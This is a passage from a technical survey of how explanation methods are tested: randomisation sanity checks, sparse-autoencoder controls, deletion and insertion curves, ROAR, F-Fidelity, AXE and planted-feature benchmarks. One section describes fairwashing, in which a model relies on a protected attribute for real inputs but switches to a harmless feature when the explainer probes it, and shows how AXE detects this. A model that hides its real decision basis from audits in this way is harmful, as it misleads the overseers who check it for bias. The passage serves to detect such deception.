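| The four blocks below as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
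| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the check. The top two rows are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the model still has nearly all its learned weights there. The comparison also ignored signs, because SmoothGrad's scores were absolute values. The bottom row is a fairer test, and the gap between the methods is small there. The check used only 40 images, all of apple leaves.

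SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the images, against 32% for Grad-CAM. Given the previous result, this difference may not mean that SmoothGrad explains the classifier better. Diseased spots contrast strongly with the rest of the leaf, so a method that mostly follows contrast would highlight them regardless of what the classifier had learned.

### What passing and failing license

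An explainer that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator and returned the noise would explain nothing about the model. It would still score extremely well on the weight test, because its maps would change completely whenever a single weight changed. Reversing the sign of every score in a correct attribution doesn't affect the test result either. Sensitivity to the weights is therefore not enough to support any claim about how a model reached its output.

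Many claims about what a model has learned require the explanation to change when the model's weights are randomised. If someone says that a heat map shows what a network learned about pneumonia, the map has to be different for a network that has learned nothing about pneumonia. Some claims don't require this, since Adebayo and colleagues note that an explanation that ignores the weights may still describe the architecture, and that untrained convolutional networks already do some useful image processing.

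Failing this test counts against an explainer only if the randomisation changed what the network does with that input, and if the similarity measure keeps the information the explanation is supposed to convey. The tester should check the network's outputs before comparing the explanation maps. Using an image with a second, irrelevant object also helps, because otherwise there may be only one plausible place to highlight.

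Greater sensitivity doesn't bring better explanations in other respects either. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested five explainers on 11 image classifiers. Pretraining made the explanations depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently make them agree better with regions that people had marked. (That is a result about plausibility, so it doesn't show that the explanations were wrong.)

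It is sensible to use a random comparison to decide whether a result should be interpreted at all. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which describes a method for reading a model's neurons, sets two checks against chance results, and a profile must pass both before anyone interprets it. Seven further checks only restrict how the interpretation can be used, for example by measuring how much it depends on the number or length of the prompts.

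### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same comparison works for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies used the weights from before training. Others replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and either kept the learned embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) or randomised them too.

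They scored 100 features from each SAE automatically. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature. They measured these judgements by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. In the largest model, the curves for trained and random networks overlapped. In smaller models, the random networks did somewhat worse. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

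In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it occurred, so that words could not be recognised. Scores fell close to chance, even though models with random weights had scored well on real words. The score therefore seems to depend mainly on whether a feature can recognise particular words.

In layer 20 of a fully random network, one feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions (a company) and Tony Stark. It is easy to describe such a feature and to predict when it will respond. A network can have one without any training because each token enters as a fixed vector, and random layers preserve some trace of that vector.

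Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it stayed low. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, a difference that the average interpretability score does not show.

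### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE and left the language model unchanged.

An SAE's encoder decides when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the space of activations. Each of the three controls restricts one of these parts:

- The frozen decoder keeps random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns normally.
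- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns normally.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights. Only the thresholds for activation and the decoder learn.

In the headline results, the best control scored close to a fully trained SAE on three tests. On automated interpretability, the control scored 0.87 (0.88 in the detailed results) and the trained SAE scored 0.90. On sparse probing, which predicts a concept such as positive sentiment from a single feature, the control scored 0.69 and the SAE 0.72. On causal editing, which might swap features so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French, the control scored 0.73 and the SAE 0.72.

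But these figures come from different controls, and no single control matches the trained SAE on all of them. The table shows one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
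| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but does much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but does much worse when probing uses five features.

It also matters which part of the SAE a metric tests. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder controls leave the encoder free to learn, so their good scores on these metrics don't show that random features are interpretable. The frozen encoder is the better control for these two metrics, and it does score lower. Its probing score is 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50, and only about 30% of its features score above 0.7 on interpretability.

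The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A direction $d$ of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can take the form

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely, so $d$ can reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out pointing straight at the feature, but not leaning towards it.

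The paper answers part of this. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which cuts the free part to 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the single-feature probing score only to 0.64. The paper also reports that the directions in ordinary SAEs move little at first. One SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions were still near their random starts.

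A near tie between a trained SAE and its control on the editing metric is weak evidence about either one when both score close to 0.5. The metric averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, whether fully trained or not. One control on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

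Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and tested whether the trained SAEs were better. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs on each side, a difference that isn't significant may still be real. Some of these results can fairly be called "nearly matched", but not "indistinguishable".

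### Three readings of a near tie

Neither paper concludes that SAEs find nothing the model learned, although a sceptic could read both studies that way. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs. The spread of activity over tokens also differed between trained and random networks, which is evidence against the sceptical reading.

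That favours a second interpretation, that the metrics are too weak to detect the difference. Someone might defend SAEs further by arguing that their features are meaningful only in groups, so they shouldn't be tested singly. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people label and steer features one at a time. They add that with five features the best control trails by only 3% to 8%. But that gap is generally wider than for single features, which gives the defence some support.

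The third reading is that random networks preserve real structure in the data, and that SAEs find it correctly. Suppose a few active causes $z$ produce an input $x=Dz$. A layer with random weights $W$ maps this input to $Wx=(WD)z$, which combines the same few causes along different directions. Real layers aren't linear, so this argument is only suggestive. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks may also add sparse structure of their own, even when the input is featureless noise. They leave open which effect matters more.

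This reading is compatible with either of the others, because it explains only why the random networks score well, not what the trained ones contain. It may also depend on the data. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way that word meanings are.

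A control based on word lists would help to separate the readings. For each feature, the tester would list the few tokens that activate it most, use that list to predict when the feature is active, and measure how much better the description predicts activity than the list does. For the "Stark" feature, the difference should be about zero.

| Reading | What the word-list control should show |
|---|---|
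| SAEs find nothing learned | Descriptions improve on the lists no more for trained networks than for random ones |
| The usual metric is too weak | Descriptions improve on the lists clearly more for trained networks |
| Random networks preserve structure in the data | SAEs trained directly on the token embeddings score as well as those trained on random networks |

The controls with random parts need a different extra test, because the language model underneath them was trained. A random encoder may do well at probing because Gemma has already separated positive from negative reviews, so many directions reflect the difference. It may also do well because the tester can choose the best of 73,728 features, some of which will fit any concept by chance. Running the same frozen encoder on a random transformer would distinguish these explanations. If probing stayed near 0.64, the words in the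 text and the large choice of features would be enough to explain the score. If it fell towards 0.50, the random directions must have depended on something Gemma learned.

Most groups that train SAEs at this scale have enough compute to run such controls. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on one A100 processor. They recommend training all three controls alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data and with several random seeds, and comparing the new SAE with the controls on each metric separately.

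## Removing features and measuring the model's response

Removal tests edit the input and leave the model unchanged. If a heat map gives a bird's head the highest scores, hiding the head should lower the network's output for "bird" more than hiding an equally large patch of sky. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each use one such measurement, while deletion and insertion curves use one after every step of the removal.

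### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed both curves for image classifiers. For a deletion curve, the tester:

1. ranks the features from the highest score to the lowest;
2. replaces the top-ranked features with reference values and records the model's output;
3. continues down the ranking until no original features remain;
4. plots the output against the share of features removed, and computes the area under the curve.

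A small area under the deletion curve is good because it means the output fell early. An insertion curve starts from the reference input, such as a blank image, and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good.

Suppose a film review has four informative words: "terrible", "dreadful", "not" and "funny". Without them, a model's output for "negative" is 0.1. The output rises by 0.5 if the review contains "terrible", "dreadful" or both, and by 0.3 if it contains both "not" and "funny". The table compares three rankings.

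| Ranking | Output during deletion | Deletion area | Output during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: terrible, dreadful, not, funny | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | **0.575** |
| B: not, terrible, dreadful, funny | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | **0.45** | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.45 |
| C: not, funny, terrible, dreadful | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.575 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.475 |

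Each area is the average height of the curve, with the two end values counted at half weight. For deletion with ranking A, the area is $(0.45+0.9+0.4+0.1+0.05)/4=0.475$.

Ranking B is the best of the three on deletion and the worst on insertion. Deleting "not" immediately breaks up "not funny", but inserting "not" has no effect until "funny" is inserted too. Insertion produces the same edited texts as deleting the lowest-ranked words first, so choosing between the two curves means choosing whether to remove the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked words first.

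The ranking also depends on how many words the tester deletes at each step and when the tester stops. If the tester deletes two words at a time, the deletion areas are 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B and C, so A ranks first instead of B. If the tester deletes one word at a time but stops after two, A ranks last. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies use all the pixels and others only 50%, 30% or 3.6% of them.

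The choice of reference input can change which feature ranking scores better on a deletion test, where a smaller area under the output curve is better. For the function $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,2)$ with a reference of $(0,0)$, deleting $x_1$ first gives outputs of 5, 0 and 0, and deleting $x_2$ first gives 5, 1 and 0, so the ranking that starts with $x_1$ scores better. With a reference of $(1,0)$, deleting $x_1$ first gives 5, 5 and 1, and deleting $x_2$ first gives 5, 1 and 1, so the ranking that starts with $x_2$ scores better.

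Explainers can rank differently on insertion and deletion tests. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score of seven methods on ImageNet photographs, 0.50 against 0.28 for LRP. But LRP had one of the two best deletion scores, where lower is better, at 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE. One reason, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that insertion starts from a black image, so a map that spreads its scores widely does well by restoring secondary evidence early, while deletion favours sharper maps.

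That paper and *Look at the Variance!* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) both prefer deletion because the edited images stay closer to the original. This argument holds only for the early part of the curve, since deletion also produces a blank image by the end, but Fel and colleagues add that the first steps largely determine both scores.

### When the edited input is the problem

When pixels are removed, the model's output may fall because the model has lost an important feature, or because it was not trained on images with grey patches. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the second effect can be. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network of the same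 design, trained on the edited photographs, reached 63.5%.

The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs. The first network failed mainly because the edited images were unlike its training data. This effect can differ in size between explainers, since some remove one solid patch and others scattered dots.

### Remove and retrain

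Hooker and colleagues' solution is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The tester computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in each. The tester then trains a new network from random weights on the edited training images and measures its accuracy on the edited test images. The tester repeats this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time. Low accuracy is evidence that the explainer works, because it means the removed pixels held information that the new network couldn't get from the rest of the image.

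Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on three sets of photographs, at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad didn't beat the random ranking either, but two similar methods beat it by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Part of the failure may come from the signs of the scores, because a strongly negative score puts a pixel at the bottom of the ranking. When their scores were squared, the three basic methods did slightly better than random.

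Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained, which makes these results less alarming. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original model. Steady accuracy is weaker evidence that the removed pixels were uninformative to it. Suppose the original model relies on "terrible" and ignores "dreadful", though both words always appear together. A faithful attribution ranks "terrible" first. When that word is removed, the retrained model learns to use "dreadful" instead, so its accuracy holds up and the faithful attribution gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether an explainer finds the key features of the dataset.

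Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data illustrates this. They generated 16 features as

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries. They then tested the worst possible ranking, with the four informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early. With ROAR it held until 75% of the features were gone, which Hooker and colleagues count as a success for ROAR.

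But the other twelve features contain the shared noise $\eta$, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise, as the weighbridge model subtracted the lorry's empty weight. Removing them damages the trained model because it uses them. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the label, while plain deletion gave a more accurate picture of which features the trained model uses.

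Retraining also lets the network learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an explainer marks every pixel of a handwritten 3, removing those pixels leaves a hole in the shape of a 3. The retrained network can recognize the digit from the hole, so accuracy stays high and a good explainer scores poorly.

The shape of the removed region also affects the score. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of birds. When they removed half of each image, the retrained model's accuracy was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for a single rectangle. When they removed 90%, it was 62% and 5%. Neither kind of removal uses any information about a model. The rectangle lowers accuracy more because it also removes the neighbouring pixels that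 could substitute for each missing one.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real explainers. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did the same in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on a small scale. Its explainer scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR but matched it after the researchers smoothed the explainer's maps.

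This casts doubt on ROAR's high scores as well as its low ones. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. A random ranking of single pixels is a poor control for a map made of solid patches. A better control would give each photograph the map of a different photograph, which would keep the typical shape of the patches but break their link to the image.

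### Fine-tuning on random gaps

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, try to make the model used to gaps without telling it anything about the explainer. They copy the model and briefly train the copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of all $d$ features. To score an explanation, they take its top $s$ features and remove a random selection of them, containing

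$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$$

features, where $\alpha$ is a share that the tester chooses. For an image of 1,000 pixels with $s=400$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, this removes 100 pixels instead of 200, so the gaps are never larger than those the copy has practised on. They repeat the random selection and average the fall in accuracy. One copy serves for every explainer, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

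To check the score, Zheng and colleagues replaced growing shares of an explainer's output with noise, assuming that more noise means a worse explanation. A good test should rank the explanations in that order. The table shows the rank correlations for a classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-100) when the test removes important features. The signs are set so that 1 means the right order and $-1$ the reverse.

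| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared plus noise | Grad-CAM plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 |

When the same four tests removed the unimportant features first instead, all of them ranked the explanations perfectly. For Grad-CAM, plain removal therefore ranked the explanations correctly or almost backwards depending only on which features were removed first.

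Partial removal without fine-tuning already solves the problem for SmoothGrad-Squared, so fine-tuning helps only in harder cases. It adds almost nothing on text, because removal without it was already nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues suggest first measuring the model's accuracy at several levels of random masking, and skipping fine-tuning if accuracy doesn't drop much.

F-Fidelity still scores a fine-tuned copy of the model, so the objection to ROAR applies in a milder form. A tester could at least check how often the copy and the original agree on unedited inputs. The evidence for F-Fidelity also depends on the starting explanation being good, since adding noise to a worthless explanation may not make it worse.

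### Keeping the same amount of text

Another fix for language models is soft removal, which keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to its attribution score and otherwise sets it to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this method. An explainer that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so the model's output changes less. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average number of words kept ranged from 8 for one explainer to 80 for random scores. The random scores beat six of the seven real explainers on the test of whether high-scoring words are sufficient to preserve the model's output.

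Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power, chosen so that the expected share of words kept is the same for all explainers. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 keep an average of 1.1 words. Taking their square roots gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which keep an average of 1.7 words without changing the words' ranking. They repeat the test with target shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the resulting curve.

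With this control, random scores had the worst average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, another language model. The matching test of comprehensiveness is less reassuring, because random scores beat three of the eight real explainers on average for Llama and all eight for Mistral on one set of film-review sentences.

Grad-ELLM, an explainer that Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the best average for Llama on that test, at 0.919. Its lead depends on one dataset of yes/no questions, where scores are several times larger than on the other four. Averaged over those four, Grad-ELLM scores 0.55 and comes fourth, behind two explainers with 0.57 and narrowly behind a third. Huang and Chan chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by the same metric. The control therefore removes one unfair advantage, but the comparison is still not neutral. Huang and Chan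 also acknowledge that zeroed word vectors remain unlike ordinary text.

### AXE: scoring explanations without editing inputs

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject removing features as a test. They argue that an explanation of how a model treats real inputs shouldn't depend on how the model treats artificial ones. They also reject comparison with an ideal explanation. Benchmarks often use a linear model's coefficients as the ideal, but common measures of agreement compare only the coefficients' ranks and signs. An explanation then gets the same score whether the coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

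Their alternative, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. It works on tables of data:

1. For one input, take the $n$ features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.
2. Find the $k$ other inputs in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for these neighbours.
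4. Repeat for every input, using each one's own explanation. The AXE score is the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a model returns 1 when $x_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the data form four clusters around $(2,2)$, $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,-2)$. For the input $(2,2)$, the nearest neighbours on $x_1$ all have an output of 1, so an explanation based on $x_1$ predicts the output correctly. For an explanation based on $x_2$, about half of the nearest neighbours have an output of 0. A sensitivity test with small steps gives the same result for both explanations, because a small change to either feature leaves the output at 1.

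Rawal and colleagues used AXE to detect fairwashing, the practice of hiding a model's unfairness behind an innocent explanation. In the attack they studied, the model bases its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, when it receives real data. It switches to a harmless feature when it receives the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so those explainers report the harmless feature.

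Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations that named either the protected attribute or the harmless feature, then scored them in ten settings from lending and criminal-justice data. AXE scored the honest explanation higher in all ten. A test that changes the top-ranked feature failed to do so in three settings, and one that changes the lowest-ranked feature failed in seven. In one lending case, AXE scored the honest explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68, while the test that changes the top-ranked feature scored them 0.03 and 0.15. These sensitivity tests change features and measure the model's response, as do the explainers they score, so the same model can fool both.

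AXE can reward a wrong explanation, because a feature can predict the output without the model using it. Suppose a lender's model uses only race, and postcode matches race exactly in the data. An explanation that names postcode then scores as well as one that names race, so AXE misses the fairwashing. Changing the postcode and rerunning the model would expose it, because the output would stay the same. Rawal and colleagues' experiments didn't cover this case, because the harmless features in them predicted the output much less well than the protected attribute did.

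The opposite error is possible as well. The weighbridge model uses a lorry's empty weight, but that weight is unrelated to the predicted cargo, so neighbours chosen by empty weight alone would be no help. (AXE as published needs a yes/no output, but the same reasoning would apply to "heavy" and "light" cargo.)

Finding neighbours also requires a sensible scale for each feature, and when there are many features, even the nearest neighbours may be far away. Rawal and colleagues found that AXE's rankings were broadly similar for $k$ from 1 to 9.

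### Steering internal features

Editing can also test attributions for a model's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using an SAE with 32,768 features. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell from the SAE features whether a film-review sentence was positive. They then used SHAP to score each feature's influence on each classifier.

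For comparison, they steered GPT-2 directly by raising the activation of one feature at the last word of a sentence and rebuilding the layer's activations. They then measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features and computed two correlations between the scores and the effects. The first ignores signs and tests whether high-scoring features have large effects. The second tests whether the sign of the score predicts the direction of the effect.

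| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| SHAP, neural classifier | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural classifier | **0.28** | −0.05 |

(Bold figures remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.)

SHAP gave a weak indication of which features mattered and no usable indication of direction. Much of the failure on direction probably comes from averaging. For the linear classifier, the score of feature $j$, averaged over 2,000 sentences, is

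$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(\bar{x}_j-\mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average activation in those sentences, and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 reference sentences from the same dataset. The two averages differ mainly by chance, so chance decides whether $\Phi_j$ has the same sign as the weight. The weights themselves predicted direction fairly well.

Scores for single sentences support this reading. In a related experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off one feature at a time and looked only at features that were active in the sentence. For the linear classifier, the sentence's own SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects, compared with $-0.31$ for the averaged scores. The sentence's own scores were no better correlated with the size of the effects, and for the neural classifier the averaged scores did clearly better, with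 a correlation of 0.37 compared with 0.08.

Agreement between explainers did not indicate how well they matched the effects of steering. On the neural classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, well above their correlations with those effects. The significant results are also fragile, because when Xie and Al-Moubayed drew 20 features at random ten times, no single correlation remained significant after correction.

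They also edited the text itself. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 (guessing gives 0.5). When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the area was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion shifts many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

This study used SHAP to explain the classifiers but used steering to measure GPT-2's response. A feature can help a classifier recognise a positive review without affecting which word GPT-2 writes next, so a SHAP score could be correct about the classifier and still fail the steering test.

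## Testing explanations against a known answer

In a known-answer test, researchers fix or measure the correct explanation of a model beforehand, then compare an explainer's output with it directly. They can obtain a model with a known explanation in three ways.

| Approach | What the researchers know | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a decisive feature in the training data | Which feature an accurate model must use | What else the model responds to |
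| Write the model's weights by hand or with a compiler | Every step of the computation | Whether trained models work in a similar way |
| Train a model under constraints that force a chosen computation | Which components affect the output, for the kinds of change made in training | Whether other kinds of change would give the same answer |

### A stamp on an X-ray

Suppose a hospital stamps every X-ray of a sick patient and no others. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the lungs show a shadow and $x_2$ be 1 if the X-ray has a stamp. In this hospital's data, both match the diagnosis perfectly. The table shows three networks that predict illness when their output is above 0.5. The middle and last columns describe a sick patient's X-ray, $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference input.

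| Network | Accuracy | Output with the stamp erased | Accuracy after relabelling | Shapley values (lungs, stamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $x_1$ | 100% | 1 | 50% | (1, 0) |
| B: $x_2$ | 100% | 0 | 100% | (0, 1) |
| C: $0.45x_1+0.55x_2$ | 100% | 0.45 | 100% | (0.45, 0.55) |

The Shapley value correctly gives the stamp no credit in Network A, because Network A never uses it. A tester who planted the stamp might assume that it is the right answer for every accurate network, and so mark this explanation as completely wrong. Erasing the stamp and rerunning the network would prevent this mistake, since A's output stays at 1.

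Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, change the labels so that a network must use the planted feature to be accurate. With X-rays, the tester would toss a coin to give each image a new label, then stamp only the images newly labelled "sick". The lungs now carry no information about the label, so a network that ignores the stamp has an expected accuracy of 50%. By luck, it would get 15 or more of 20 test images right about 2% of the time, but its chance of getting 150 or more of 200 right is below one in a billion. High accuracy on a reasonably large test set therefore shows that the network uses the stamp.

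Only then does it make sense to score the explanation. Zhou and colleagues compute the share of the attribution that falls on the planted feature,

$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the region where a stamp can appear. Suppose a heat map for Network B has absolute scores that add up to 6 inside $F$ and 4 outside it. The share is 60%. If $F$ covers a fifth of the image, a map with evenly spread scores would get 20%, so the explainer has found the stamp. But it has also put 40% of the attribution on parts of the image that Network B ignores. The same region counts on unstamped X-rays, because B treats a missing stamp as evidence of health.

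Network C shows a gap in the guarantee. Its diagnosis always follows the stamp, so relabelling doesn't lower its accuracy, but the lungs still change its output by 0.45. A correct explanation therefore attributes only 55% of that output to the stamp. Training on coin-toss labels should make such a network unlikely, since the lungs only add noise to its output. A tester can check whether a network uses the lungs by swapping them between X-rays and measuring how much its output changes.

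The problem with Network A has occurred in published work. Adebayo and colleagues built a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly, and they assumed that the background was the only correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify the images accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone, so a heat map that highlighted the dog might have been correct.

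### What explainers recovered from planted data

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, using random labels and one of five planted artefacts, such as a watermark or a blurred border. They kept the 70% of networks with an accuracy above 95%. SHAP did best of five explainers, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in the planted region. That score is less impressive because the region covered 40% of the image on average.

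They also randomly labeled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A classifier reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. These make up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the classifier's attention weights, barely more than chance would give them. Systems that select words first and classify from the selection did much better, and nearly all of them picked out the altered articles almost perfectly. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, some systems selected those as well.

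An earlier benchmark, BAM, compares an explainer's scores across two networks instead of checking them against one correct map. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Every object appears in every kind of scene, and each of the 100,000 images has an object label and a scene label. One network learned to name the object and the other to name the scene, so an explainer should give the object a higher score in the first network than in the second.

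Yang and Kim checked that the networks behaved as intended. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy also fell to the level of guessing. Zhou and colleagues point out that this second check is weaker because the grey images are unlike the network's training data.

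Grad-CAM separated the two networks better than the other heat maps did, while guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both. In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it had almost no effect on a network's output. Most explainers still scored the dog much higher than the scenery it covered, in over 80% of images. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the exceptions.

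Grad-CAM got the opposite result on CLEVR-XAI. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated pictures of 3 to 10 simple objects, with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The heat map should highlight the object that the question asks about. The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. For those correct answers, the table gives the average share of the heat map that fell on the right object.

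| Explainer | Object in question | Object in question, if large | Any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Object size probably explains part of the conflict over Grad-CAM. Its maps are coarse, and many objects in CLEVR-XAI are tiny, while BAM's are a third to a half the size of the image. Grad-CAM's share triples when the object is large, but it is still the lowest in the table.

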